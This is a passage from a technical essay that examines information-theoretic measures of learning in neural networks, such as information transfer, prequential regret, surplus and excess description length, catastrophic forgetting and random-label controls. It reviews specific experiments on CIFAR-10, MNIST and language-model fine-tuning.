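| None (CIFAR-10 directly) | – | 3.53 | 3.53 |

The three totals are almost identical, and 6% to 7% below the direct figure. This agreement isn't guaranteed, because the first column comes from encoding the smaller task's labels and the second from encoding the labels of all ten classes. It requires what a network learned from the vehicles to save about as many nats on the whole task as on the vehicle task. If both routes end in equally good networks, vehicle training saves 3.53 − 2.23 = 1.30 on the whole task, slightly more than the 1.07 it saves on the vehicle task. This may be because pictures of vehicles also teach the network about edges and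 textures that help with animals.

Information transfer is also twice as high for animals as for vehicles, and the number of classes can't account for all of that. A uniform guess takes only 29% more nats per label with the six animal classes than with the four vehicle classes. Some of the difference must come from how much there is to learn about the animals' appearance.

Other combinations agree less well. After a network has learned vehicles and then animals, the whole task should add only the distinction between the two and whatever the network has forgotten about vehicles. Learning the whole task gave 1.11 and relearning vehicles gave 0.48, which leaves 0.63 for the distinction, but measuring the distinction directly gave 0.40. With the order reversed, the inferred value was 0.54 and the direct measurement was 0.35. These gaps of about 0.2 are no larger than those in the table, but they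 are more than half of the directly measured values.

The amount of information two tasks share should also be the same whichever is learned first. Learning vehicles first reduced the transfer for animals from 2.18 to 1.45, a drop of 0.73, but learning animals first reduced the transfer for vehicles from 1.07 to 0.54, a drop of 0.53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that about a quarter of the information used to classify animals is shared with vehicles, which matches the smaller drop, while the larger drop would imply a third.

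The reported results are single values without error bars, so we cannot tell how much of each gap is random variation. A difference of 1,000 nats between two tasks is therefore much safer to interpret than one of 200. Additivity does not show that the scale is right either, because the values would still add up if they were all doubled.

### What is new in a dataset

Zhang and colleagues also compared MNIST with datasets in the same format. Training an 18-layer network on ten handwritten Japanese characters gave more transfer than training it on MNIST's ten digits, and training it on English letters, in 47 classes, gave still more. One would expect this order from the difficulty of the tasks, although having 47 classes also allows a larger saving on each label.

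They then repeated the measurements starting from a network already trained on MNIST. Transfer fell considerably for the Japanese characters and the letters, which, like digits, consist of pen strokes. It fell less for Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. There was little transfer from a second collection of handwritten digits or from MNIST with its classes renamed.

When the classes are renamed, the network only has to learn the new names, which take about 22 bits, or 0.015 thousand nats, to specify. In practice it needs more information than that, because it starts out confidently predicting the old names. But a few examples of each class are enough to show which new name belongs to which group. For an untrained network, the renamed dataset should give as much transfer as ordinary MNIST, since that network does not favour either set of names.

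Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) found that no tested model forgot its first task when the second was a permuted version of the first. They reason that a network trained on renamed digits has little to forget. However, the "shuffled MNIST" task in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching* (2017), one of the papers they cite here, rearranges the pixels and keeps the labels unchanged. Filters that detect pen strokes are of little use on scrambled images, so the measurement with renamed labels doesn't explain results on that task.

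### Networks with different pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on one dataset before using it for another. If transfer responds to useful structure, more relevant pretraining should give a network a greater information advantage, which is the number of nats it saves compared with a reference model. The table compares each of four 18-layer networks of the same design with a pretrained AlexNet. "Distorted CIFAR-10" is CIFAR-10 with altered colours.

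| Pretraining | Advantage on CIFAR-10 (thousand nats) | Accuracy after 100 examples (%) | Accuracy after 10,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.49 | 46.6 | 82.6 |
| Distorted CIFAR-10 | 1.33 | 71.9 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet | 2.44 | 58.9 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet, then distorted CIFAR-10 | 4.05 | 87.9 | 93.3 |

Pretraining on distorted CIFAR-10 gives higher accuracy with 100 examples, while pretraining on ImageNet gives higher accuracy with 10,000. Information advantage is higher overall for ImageNet, and highest for the network pretrained on both. Some of this agreement between accuracy and information advantage is to be expected, because the two accuracy columns measure points in the same learning process that the codelength sums over.

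The same pattern appears with language models on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Extra training on SNLI, an earlier dataset for the same task, increased the advantage of BERT-base by 1.44 thousand nats and that of the larger RoBERTa by 1.61 thousand. The two gains are reassuringly similar, given that the models are quite different.

### What remains after a network forgets

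Networks trained on one task after another usually lose the ability to do the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues divided Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into four tasks of 50 classes. They trained a 56-layer network on each in turn, with a separate final layer for each task. By the end, its accuracy on the first task was 7.1%, compared with 56.6% for a network trained on that task alone.

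The network still held most of the measured information. Over the four tasks, it had 41.8 thousand nats, or 73% of the 57.3 thousand held by a network trained on all four at once. That total includes the task it had just learned, on which it had lost nothing. The share was 65% for the three earlier tasks and 57% for the first task alone. A similar experiment with LSTMs and text on four topics gave 76% overall and 68% without the last topic.

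Accuracy and transfer can diverge like this because the final layer for the first task stays fixed while the rest of the network changes. The network may still produce features that separate the old classes, but the old final layer no longer maps them to the right classes. Under the prequential code, the network retrains on the coding set, so this mismatch lengthens the code only until training corrects it. Zhang and colleagues checked this by retraining only the final layer, which has less than 2% of the weights. Accuracy on the first task rose from 7.1% to 53.8%, and the average over all four tasks rose from 27.9% to 56.7%.

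They also tested elastic weight consolidation, a method that reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It raised the average accuracy on the four tasks to 44.5%, but the measured information fell slightly, to 38.6 thousand nats. When both networks then learned to classify all 200 classes together, the network trained without the penalty reached 33.9% accuracy, compared with 29.7% for the one trained with it. Here the information measure predicted later learning better than past accuracy did, although the "future" task reused the earlier tasks' classes.

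It is less clear that the surviving information is a memory of the earlier tasks. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained networks on 19 small image tasks in sequence, then trained others on the same sequence with one task left out. They compared the two by retraining each network's final layer on the omitted task. Just after that point in the sequence, the network that had trained on the task was 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate on it. By the end of the sequence, the difference was at most 2.3 points for each of the nine tasks they report, so almost everything that seemed to survive could have been learned from the other tasks.

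The CIFAR-10 measurements allow the same comparison in nats. A network that had learned vehicles and then animals gained 0.48 thousand nats from relearning vehicles, while one that had learned only animals gained 0.54 thousand from learning vehicles for the first time. The earlier vehicle training reduced the gain by only 0.06 thousand, which is well within the inconsistencies described above. When the order was reversed, the gain from animals was 0.80 thousand for relearning and 1.45 thousand for first learning, so the network had kept a substantial part of what was specific to animals.

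Three of the four researchers who introduced information transfer returned to the question in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (Zhang, Dou and Wu, 2022), where they instead measured accuracy after further training on new tasks. As the network trained on a sequence of tasks, it kept improving on new ones, but more slowly than when it trained on all the tasks together. They also built artificial tasks with known underlying features and found that the network's learned features deteriorated whenever the current task did not use them.

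## Why is information transfer close to zero on random labels?

In a short appendix, Zhang and colleagues measure information transfer on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with random ones, at different training-set sizes. With random labels, transfer stays close to zero at every size, whereas their other measurements give about 3,530 nats for the full set of real labels. Their explanation is that remembering the labels of past examples does not shorten the code for future ones. Since a network can still reach high accuracy on randomly labelled training data, they conclude that the measure counts only general information.

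### What the appendix leaves open

Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the coding set had random or true labels in this experiment. One version of their paper defines the coding set as the k examples that follow the n training examples in the same dataset, which suggests that its labels were random too. But they could have trained the network on random labels and then encoded true ones, which would be a different test.

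The paper also does not state whether the network had memorised its training labels at the time of measurement. It says that a model "could achieve high accuracy on the training set", but gives no figure for the one used. The general settings include early stopping on a validation set, which with random labels could end training before the network memorises much. No network can be expected to encode random validation labels in fewer than 3.32 bits each, and an untrained network starts at about that level. The validation loss therefore has almost no room to improve, and it rises once the network becomes confident. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also observed that their networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the training set. If early stopping applied, the "trained" network may have differed little from the untrained one, and a transfer near zero would not be evidence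 about memorisation.

Early stopping doesn't always prevent memorisation when some of the labels follow a rule. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 photographs of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In small or shallow networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest error on new cats and dogs after they had fitted every car, so stopping at the lowest validation error would not have prevented memorisation. This result depends on the correctly labelled cats and dogs, which let the validation error keep falling during training. If all the labels are random, the networks have no rule to learn that would lower it.

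Reporting the network's training accuracy alongside its information transfer would easily remove the doubt about whether it memorised the random labels. Attri and Guth, for example, stopped training early only if average accuracy on the training images had reached at least 99.999% and the training loss was almost zero. A network that meets this standard on random labels must have memorised them.

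### Three sets of labels to encode

After training a network on random labels, a researcher can encode three different sets of labels, and each answers a different question.

| Labels to encode | Question | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|
| New random labels for new images | Does the measure report general information when there is none? | About zero at most, and negative if the network is overconfident |
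| True labels of new images | Did the network learn anything about images that helps with the real task? | Positive or negative, depending on the network and its training |
| The random training labels, with their own images | How much did the network memorise? | Up to about 16,600 bits for 5,000 labels in ten classes |

The appendix most likely describes encoding new random labels, which tests the measure for false alarms. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* considers the same case for its own measure and reaches a similar conclusion.

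Information transfer could be above zero for true labels, because the images still contain edges, textures and objects. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes networks fitted to random labels as not generalising at all, whether their predictions are compared with random or true labels for the test images. But the networks made those predictions without further training. Once a network retrains on the coding set, what it learned about images could shorten the code, even if its first predictions are no better than guesses.

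Encoding the memorised labels breaks the rule that the coding set must be fresh, so the result isn't strictly information transfer, but it is a useful check that the network memorised something for the measure to exclude. Encoding 5,000 random labels takes at least 5,000 × 3.322 = 16,610 bits on average with an untrained network, and almost none with a network that has memorised them. If the difference between the two networks is 16,000 bits on the memorised labels and roughly zero on new random labels, the trained network has stored a great deal and the measure has excluded it. Reporting both figures would make the appendix much stronger evidence.

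### Why the transfer can't be much above zero

When the coding set has new random labels, the upper limit on information transfer follows from the definition of codelength, regardless of the network or how it was trained.

Take one new label from C classes. It is equally likely to be any of them, and nothing available to the network carries information about which one it is. The network gives the classes probabilities q₁ to q_C, which add up to 1. The average number of bits needed for the label is the average cost over the classes:

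$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q_y\right] = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}-\log_2 q_c = -\frac{1}{C}\log_2\left(q_1 q_2\cdots q_C\right)$$

The product of C positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. Here that means each class has probability 1/C, so the average code length can't be less than log₂ C bits per label. With two classes, if the network gives each a probability of 0.5, each label takes exactly 1 bit. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, a label takes 0.15 bits when the class given 0.9 is correct and 3.32 bits when it isn't, for an average of 1.74.

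This is a special case of a general result in information theory, that a code is shortest on average when its probabilities match the true ones. For random labels the true probabilities are uniform, so any preference between the classes makes the code longer on average.

The same limit applies to every label in the prequential code. By the time the network reaches the tenth label, it has trained on the first nine, but they carry no information about the tenth either. The average costs add up, so k labels take at least k log₂ C bits on average, whether the run starts from the untrained network θ₀ or the trained network M. Subtracting the codelength for M from that for θ₀ then gives

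$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{IT}^{k}(M)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[L^{\text{preq}}_{\theta_0}(y_{1:k}\mid x_{1:k})\right] - k\log_2 C$$

The right-hand side is the untrained run's excess over a uniform guess. If that run predicts uniformly throughout, the excess is zero and the expected transfer can't be positive.

In practice, the untrained run may have an excess too, because training on random labels as it works through the coding set can make it overconfident. Suppose it averages 3.5 bits per label over 5,000 labels in ten classes. Its excess is then about 890 bits, and a trained network that kept its predictions closer to uniform could have positive transfer of up to that amount. The saving would be real, but it would come from better-judged confidence, not from a rule connecting images to labels.

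The limit applies to the average, but a single run is very unlikely to beat it by much, because there are few short descriptions, which is also why random labels are incompressible. For coin tosses, *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* puts the chance of saving more than 20 bits at less than one in a million, and the same reasoning holds for ten equally likely classes. Luck therefore can't plausibly explain a run that encodes 5,000 new random labels in 16,500 bits, 110 fewer than the uniform code.

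A related theorem helps explain how a network can predict its random training labels well and still save nothing on new ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) considers classifiers that may be chosen after seeing the random labels, including networks that memorise them. It proves that, with high probability, the bits such a classifier saves per label over a uniform guess are at most roughly the length of its shortest description divided by the number of labels. A classifier with a 10,000-bit description could save at most about 0.2 bits per label on 50,000 random labels. To predict them all, it needs a description about as long as the labels themselves. A longer description doesn't help a trained network predict a new set of random labels, because the network was fixed before they were drawn and any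 label information in its weights is about other labels.

The theorem is a version of the "no free lunch" results that Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. One of these states that every learning algorithm has the same accuracy on unseen examples, 50% with two classes, when averaged equally over all possible labellings. Assigning labels at random selects each of these labellings with equal probability. Goldblum and colleagues stress that real datasets are very different, because their labels can be compressed to far fewer bits than a uniform code would use.

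The small upper limit in the control would therefore also apply to a much larger network, a network trained for ten times as long, or a lookup table, so it is not a finding about neural networks.

### Overconfidence can push it below zero

Information transfer has no matching lower limit. The number of bits needed to encode a label grows indefinitely as the network's probability for the correct class approaches zero, so training on random labels can make the transfer strongly negative.

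Attri and Guth show that memorising networks become overconfident on new images. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in each of three conditions: true labels, random labels, and random pixels in place of the photographs. Within each condition, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. After every pass through the data, they recorded each network's predictions for every training and test image.

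With random labels, the 20 networks' predictions for the training images diverged temporarily, then agreed almost perfectly once all the networks had memorised the same labels. On test images, the networks became more confident but disagreed more and more with one another, and their accuracy stayed near chance. In further runs that varied the starting weights, the predictions for test images were spread evenly over the classes, so the confidence came from the starting weights rather than the labels. With true labels, the networks disagreed little on either set of images.

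Networks trained on random pixels disagreed on unseen inputs about as much as they would have if each had favoured a class chosen independently. Networks trained on photographs with random labels disagreed somewhat less, so their predictions on new images had something in common, though not enough to predict a label.

Suppose a network has this kind of confidence, giving one of ten classes a probability of 0.9 and dividing the other 0.1 equally among the other nine. A new random label matches that class one time in ten and takes 0.15 bits to encode. The other nine times it takes 6.49 bits, so the average is 5.86 bits, or 2.54 more than with a uniform guess. If the network stayed this confident while the untrained run predicted uniformly, the transfer would be −254 bits over 100 labels and about −12,700 bits over 5,000.

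Averaging the 20 networks' predictions would remove most of the penalty. If each network gave a probability of 0.9 to a class chosen independently at random, a code based on their average would take about 3.7 bits per label instead of 5.86. This reduction would be a sign that the networks' confidence is unfounded, because averaging networks that were confident for a good reason would leave their confidence largely intact.

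Attri and Guth did not measure information transfer, and their test loss compares predictions with the true labels, so it is not the codelength of new random labels that the control requires. But the average codelength of new random labels depends only on how unequal a network's probabilities are, so their finding of high confidence on unseen images is enough to show that this codelength would be well above that of a uniform guess.

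Zhang and colleagues report values close to zero, not far below it, even though memorising networks are very overconfident. Early stopping is one possible reason, since a network that stopped before memorising its labels would still predict almost uniformly. Another is that their formula uses a uniform code for the first block, which hides overconfidence where it is likely to be greatest. The two runs may also become more alike, because the network that started untrained is fitting random labels too. Once both are equally overconfident, further labels add nothing to the difference on average. The appendix doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

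Bornschein and colleagues' calibration can reduce the problem. As the number that scales the network's outputs approaches zero, the probabilities become uniform, which is the best possible prediction for random labels. This number has to be fitted to labels the network has not yet trained on, because the network's confidence in labels it has memorised appears fully justified. One of their methods sets aside a tenth of the labels already sent and fits the number to those. Another, which they call *forward-calibration*, encodes a new batch of labels, uses it to adjust the number, and only then trains the network on it. Bob can repeat either procedure, so the result is still a real code.

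A calibrated control should therefore give a value near zero, and an uncalibrated control can fall far below zero. A strongly negative value is correct for a network whose training has made it worse at predicting new labels. So the definition alone does not imply a value close to zero, and an exact zero could result from a gain and a loss that cancel out.

### Unequal label frequencies can push it above zero

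Random labels need not be equally common. Suppose an experimenter labels each image red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1, whatever the image shows. Knowing these frequencies helps to predict an image's label, even though none of the image's features do.

An untrained network that gives each class a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit for the first label. A network that has learned the frequencies needs 0.15 bits if the label is red and 3.32 if it is blue. On average, that is

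$$0.9\times 0.152 + 0.1\times 3.322 = 0.469\ \text{bits}$$

So training saves 0.53 bits on the first label. This is general information because it helps to predict new labels from the same source, and the measure should therefore not be zero here.

The saving per label shrinks as the untrained network learns the frequencies from the coding set. If it learned as quickly as the simple coin-toss predictor that adds half a count to each outcome, the saving would fall to 0.23 bits by the second label. Over 5,000 labels, the total would be only about 6 bits, compared with 2,655 if the untrained network never learned the frequencies. A neural network may learn them more slowly and give a larger total. If both runs use a uniform code for the first block, much of this small saving disappears.

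In this case, the lowest possible average code length per label is the entropy of the label frequencies (0.469 bits in the example) instead of log₂ C. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so transfer can be as high as the amount by which the untrained run's average code length exceeds this entropy.

This matters when researchers make random labels by shuffling the real ones, because shuffling preserves the class frequencies. On a medical dataset in which 90% of the scans are healthy, shuffled labels should give a slightly positive transfer. To get a baseline of zero, an experimenter can either draw every class with equal probability, which also changes the frequencies from those in the real task, or keep the real frequencies and give them to both starting networks.

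### What the control can detect

A large positive value for uniform random labels points to a mistake in the experiment, because the definition rules one out. The most obvious possible mistake is leakage, meaning that some of the coding set's labels were also in the training set. Each leaked label that the network has memorised saves about 3.32 bits. If 1% of a 5,000-label coding set leaked and the network memorised all of those labels, the saving would be about 166 bits.

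That saving is only 3% of the roughly 5,100 bits that Zhang and colleagues measured on real CIFAR-10 labels, so it would look close to zero on a graph scaled to fit the real-label curve. Comparing the trained run's codelength with that of the uniform code is a much stricter check, because a codelength even 20 bits shorter is very unlikely to arise by chance. But overconfidence could hide the leak from this check too, since an extra 0.034 bits on each of the other 4,950 labels would cancel the saving.

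The control would miss some programming errors if the researcher looked only at the difference between the two runs' codelengths. For example, a program might mistakenly train the network on each block before encoding it instead of afterwards. With enough training, both runs would memorise every block and encode it in almost no bits, so the difference would be close to zero, just as it would be with a correct program. Publishing both codelengths as well as the transfer would reveal the mistake, because a correct program could not produce a codelength far below 16,610 bits.

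The control can also expose labels that are not as random as they seem. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes how this can happen when experimenters never assign an image its true class, to make sure that every random label is wrong. Each label then carries information about the image, because it rules out one class. With three classes, a network that recognises the true class of a new image can exclude that class, and so needs 1 bit for the label instead of 1.58. With ten classes the saving is 0.15 bits per label, or up to 760 bits over 5,000 labels. To avoid this, the random draw must be allowed to return the true class, as it will about one time in ten on CIFAR-10.

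In medical-testing terms, the random-label control tests specificity, meaning whether the measure stays negative when there is nothing to find. Showing that it also responds when there is something to find (sensitivity) takes other evidence, such as the artificial texts on which transfer rose almost in line with the known amount of structure. The control also can't show that the measure gives the correct number of bits, because a value close to zero stays close to zero when it is halved or doubled.

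Even the evidence for specificity is limited to labels that follow no rule. Suppose a real dataset contains two nearly identical photographs of the same dog, one in the training set and one in the coding set. A network that has memorised the first photograph's label can use it to predict the second's, and the measure counts the saved bits as general information. The random-label control can't detect this error, because each photograph's label is drawn separately and memorising one doesn't help predict the other.

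## How do other information measures respond to random labels?

Other measures also measure how much a network has learned, in bits, and some of them give their highest values on random labels. Three of these measures start from the prequential codelength of the training labels and differ in what they subtract from it.

| Measure | What it subtracts, for n training labels | Expected value on random labels |
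|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | The codelength of the same labels under the final network | High, if the network memorised them |
| Surplus description length | n times the lowest loss on new data that this kind of model can reach | Near zero |
| Excess description length (EDL) | n times the final network's loss on new data | Near zero or negative |

A network that has memorised its labels needs almost no bits to encode them at the end of training, so the regret is nearly the whole codelength. Memorising random labels doesn't help the network predict new ones, so the other two measures are about zero or negative.

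### Information in the weights

The total amount a network has stored can also be defined through its weights. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses the mutual information between the weights and the training set, which is the number of bits by which seeing the weights reduces uncertainty about the data. The weights would carry no information about the labels if training produced the same weights whatever the labels were, but at least 3,322 bits if someone could read 1,000 random ten-class labels off them.

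This quantity can be infinite when training is deterministic, as Yang and colleagues note, because a number with unlimited digits could encode a whole dataset. Achille and Soatto therefore treat the weights as random. With noise in the weights, only differences larger than the noise can carry information.

They add the information in the weights to the training loss as a penalty, multiplied by a number β. For random labels, simple arithmetic predicts what this should do. Suppose the weights store I bits about n labels from C classes. The labels then take I fewer bits to encode, but the penalty rises by βI, so the total is

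$$n\log_2 C - I + \beta I = n\log_2 C - (1-\beta)I$$

Storing every label gives the lowest total when β is below 1, but storing any label raises the total when β is above 1. For 1,000 ten-class labels, memorising them all lowers the total from 3,322 bits to 2,990 at β = 0.9 and raises it to 3,654 at β = 1.1. The network should therefore switch abruptly from memorising everything to memorising nothing as β rises past 1.

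Achille and Soatto found a sharp transition of this kind when they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and their theory predicted where it would occur. The information needed to memorise the labels grew in proportion to the number of examples. With real labels, the information needed to fit the data without overfitting levelled off at a value that depended on the dataset and only weakly on the number of examples.

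Marty and colleagues offer a way to understand this difference by modelling a learner as choosing the predictor that gives the shortest total description. The total is a fixed number of bits for the predictor plus the bits needed to encode each label. A rule that takes 2,000 bits to describe and saves 3.32 bits per label makes up for its own length after about 602 labels, and its description doesn't grow as more labels are added. Random labels follow no such rule, so storing each new label adds 3.32 bits to the predictor and saves exactly 3.32 bits when the label is encoded.

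So the increase in stored information as the training set grows is a better sign of memorisation than the amount stored. A value of 100,000 bits could come from a large set of random labels or from a complicated rule, but if doubling the training set doubles the value, the network is probably storing labels one by one.

### Prequential regret and the generalisation gap

Prequential regret estimates the stored total from codelengths, without examining the weights. Yang and colleagues tested whether it tracks the generalisation gap, which is a network's test loss minus its training loss. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three depths (56, 83 and 110 layers), three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five subsets of 15,000 photographs.

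Among the networks whose training accuracy exceeded 85%, regret per label had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in classification error. On the same kinds of network, an estimate of the information in the weights correlated much less with these gaps, at 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for classification error. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the difficulty of the estimate, which requires fitting a probability distribution over all the weights.

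However, some of the 0.92 is built into the arithmetic. Adding and subtracting the test loss in the definition of regret gives

$$\underbrace{L^{\text{preq}} - nL_{\text{train}}}_{\text{regret}} = \underbrace{L^{\text{preq}} - nL_{\text{test}}}_{\text{EDL}} + n\underbrace{(L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}})}_{\text{gap}}$$

where L_train and L_test are the final network's average losses per label. Regret per label is therefore the generalisation gap plus EDL per label, so the experiment compared the gap with a quantity that already contains it. The high correlation shows that EDL did not vary in a way that hid the gap among these networks. That is useful, because regret can be computed without a test set, but it isn't independent evidence that storing more causes worse generalisation.

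The connection may also depend on the networks learning from similar data. A difficult rule also produces high regret, because the network predicts badly for a long time before learning it. Comparing datasets of different difficulty would be a stricter test of the connection than comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of test errors for deterministic training, which is meant to be lower when regret is lower. As stated, the limit never excludes any result, however low the regret. It treats the division of the examples into training and test sets as random, and rules out only results whose probability is below a certain threshold. In the worst possible result, the network gets every training label right and every test label wrong. Exactly one of the possible divisions puts every error in the test set, so the probability of this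 result is one divided by the number of possible divisions. The proof also has to encode which division was used, which makes the threshold no higher than that probability, so even the worst result is allowed.

This study used only true labels, so it did not test regret on random ones, but the equation above predicts the result. A network that memorises random ten-class labels has a gap of at least about 3.32 bits per label. If the network's predictions stayed close to uniform until it had seen each label, the regret would also be about 3.32 bits per label.

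Random labels may also violate a condition of the theorem that makes regret an upper limit on the description length of the weights. Suppose someone knows the inputs and the training procedure, sees the final weights, and works out how likely each possible set of training labels is. The theorem requires the network to give the actual labels at least as high a probability as this person would. Yang and colleagues point out that this condition fails when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that the weights almost uniquely identify the labels.

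Memorisation is the less serious failure. If a network memorises 1,000 random labels with a final loss of 0.01 bits on each, their final codelength is 10 bits, so the network gives the complete sequence a probability of about one in a thousand. The condition fails because someone who picked the class the network rated most probable for each image would recover every label, and could be almost certain of them. But because no probability can exceed 100%, regret can fall short of the description length by at most the final codelength, which here is 10 bits out of more than 3,300.

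Underfitting can even make regret negative, and a negative number can't be an upper limit on any description length. In a second experiment with 99 networks on CIFAR-100, this happened to three networks, all with training accuracy below 25%.

### Subtracting the loss on new data

For a finite training set, Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length can be written as

$$\text{SDL} = L^{\text{preq}} - nL^{*}$$

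where L* is the lowest average loss on new data that any model of the same kind can reach. With random ten-class labels, L* is the 3.32 bits of a uniform guess, so SDL is the number of bits by which the prequential codelength exceeds the uniform code's length.

On real data, L* is usually unknown. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike, replaces it with the test loss that the final network actually reaches:

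$$\text{EDL} = L^{\text{preq}} - nL_{\text{test}}$$

Calculating EDL takes only two easily recorded quantities: the loss on each training label when the network first sees it, and the final loss on test data. EDL can't be higher than SDL on average, because the final network can't do better on new data than the best possible model. The two are equal if the final network matches that model's performance.

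The paper states that the expected EDL is exactly zero on random labels. It argues that the network can't predict labels it hasn't seen, so the first pass through the data takes n log₂ C bits. Memorising those labels doesn't help with new ones, so the test loss remains log₂ C per label, and the two terms cancel.

The second step leaves out overconfidence, which can raise the test loss far above that of a uniform guess. The appendix allows for this by treating log₂ C as a lower bound on the loss. It then relies on an earlier theorem that EDL can't be negative on average. But that theorem applies only if no training step raises the expected loss on new data, so it doesn't cover a model that memorises at the expense of generalisation.

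With random labels, a network that starts with uniform predictions already has the lowest possible expected loss on new images. Any change to those predictions would raise the loss, so the network can meet the condition that loss doesn't rise on average only if it keeps giving every class the same probability on new images, however many training labels it memorises. A lookup table can do this by storing each label with its image and predicting uniformly for any image it hasn't stored. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, since fitting the training labels also changes the network's predictions for other images.

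Without the condition, EDL on random labels, like information transfer, has an upper limit but no lower one. Its average is at most the number of bits by which the prequential codelength exceeds the uniform code's length.

### The same labels under each measure

Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 images with random labels from ten classes. On its first pass it predicts almost uniformly, so encoding the labels takes 3,322 bits. It then trains for many more passes, until it fits every label. The first two rows of the table show versions of this network, one calibrated on new images and one overconfident. The third row shows a network that slowly learned a real rule with no exceptions.

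| Labels and final network | Prequential codelength (bits) | Test loss (bits per label) | Regret (bits) | SDL (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, calibrated on new images | 3,322 | 3.32 | 3,322 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, overconfident on new images | 3,322 | 8 | 3,322 | 0 | −4,678 |
| A rule, learned slowly | 3,000 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,900 |

Regret is almost the same in all three rows, so it can't show whether the network stored a thousand unrelated labels or learned a difficult rule. EDL separates the two. Its value for the overconfident network is negative because each new label now takes 4.68 bits more to encode than it did before training, and EDL multiplies this increase by the 1,000 training labels. The negative value doesn't mean that the network contains a negative amount of information.

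SDL is zero in both random cases because it depends only on the predictions made during the first pass and on the best loss that any such model could reach. It doesn't depend on the final network, so damage done in later passes doesn't affect it.

### Retraining before each block

The table assumes that the network encodes each label during a single ordinary pass and memorises the labels afterwards. With the block method, the network instead retrains before each new block, for 40 to 200 passes in Yang and colleagues' experiments. On random labels, it memorises each block before predicting the next, so it can be overconfident from the second block onwards.

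Suppose a uniform code encodes the first 100 labels, and the network then needs 8 bits for each of the other 900. The prequential codelength is 332 + 7,200 = 7,532 bits. If the network ends up fitting every training label, regret is also 7,532 bits, more than twice the 3,322 bits of information in the labels. The other 4,210 bits come from confident wrong predictions. Yang and colleagues' theorem has a separate term for these extra bits, so regret is still a valid but very loose upper limit on what the network stored.

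SDL rises from zero to 4,210 bits. EDL moves from −4,678 to −468 bits because the network is now about as overconfident during encoding as it is on the test set, so the two penalties nearly cancel. An EDL near zero could therefore come from a network that memorised nothing or from one that was badly overconfident at both stages.

EDL can even be strongly positive. If the researcher calibrated only the final network, so that its test loss returned to 3.32 bits, EDL would be 7,532 − 3,322 = 4,210 bits, although there was nothing to learn from the labels. The paper's advice that a substantially positive EDL proves the data has learnable structure therefore holds only if the prequential codelength is close to the uniform code's length. A researcher can check this by reporting the codelength alongside EDL and applying the same calibration to both terms.

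### Shuffled answers for language models

Donoway and colleagues designed EDL for fine-tuning, the further training of a model already trained on a large body of data. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. Their companion paper, *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits, often from a single example, can bring out much of the model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

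As the number of examples grows, EDL per token (a word or part of a word) falls steadily when the model already has the ability, but rises at first when the model has to learn it. The experiments covered arithmetic and reasoning tasks, with models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* tests whether EDL simply grows with the amount of training by shuffling the labels at random, and reports that EDL then "collapses to near zero". The paper's preview gives no number for this control, and no training accuracy to show how much the models had memorised. The result is good evidence that a long training run alone does not produce a large EDL, but it does not show how small a real effect EDL can detect.

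For a language model, EDL on random labels shouldn't be exactly zero. Suppose each question has four possible answers, A to D, and the untrained model gives each letter a probability of only 0.01 because it usually replies in a sentence. The first answer then takes 6.64 bits to encode. Once the model has learned to reply with a letter, a random answer takes 2 bits. If the number of bits per answer falls linearly from 6.64 to 2 over 20 examples, EDL is about 46 bits, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is correct.

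The paper notes that learning the format can distort EDL and recommends measuring only the answer. This excludes the bits that come from learning a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", but in the example above the letter is the answer, so the 46 bits would remain. EDL could be even higher for a model that initially gives the correct answers high probability, because training on shuffled labels would reduce its loss by making it less confident in them.

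The size of the control value is important for the most surprising results, where the claim is that a few bits are enough to bring out an existing skill. An offset of 46 bits is large compared with a few bits, but it hardly matters if a new skill requires thousands.

Another of their experiments supports the distinction more directly. When the researchers first taught a model the skill behind a task, such as multiplication written in a different notation, the information it needed to learn the task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Unlike shuffling labels, which removes what there is to learn, this experiment keeps the task the same and changes what the model knows beforehand.

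### Random labels that recur

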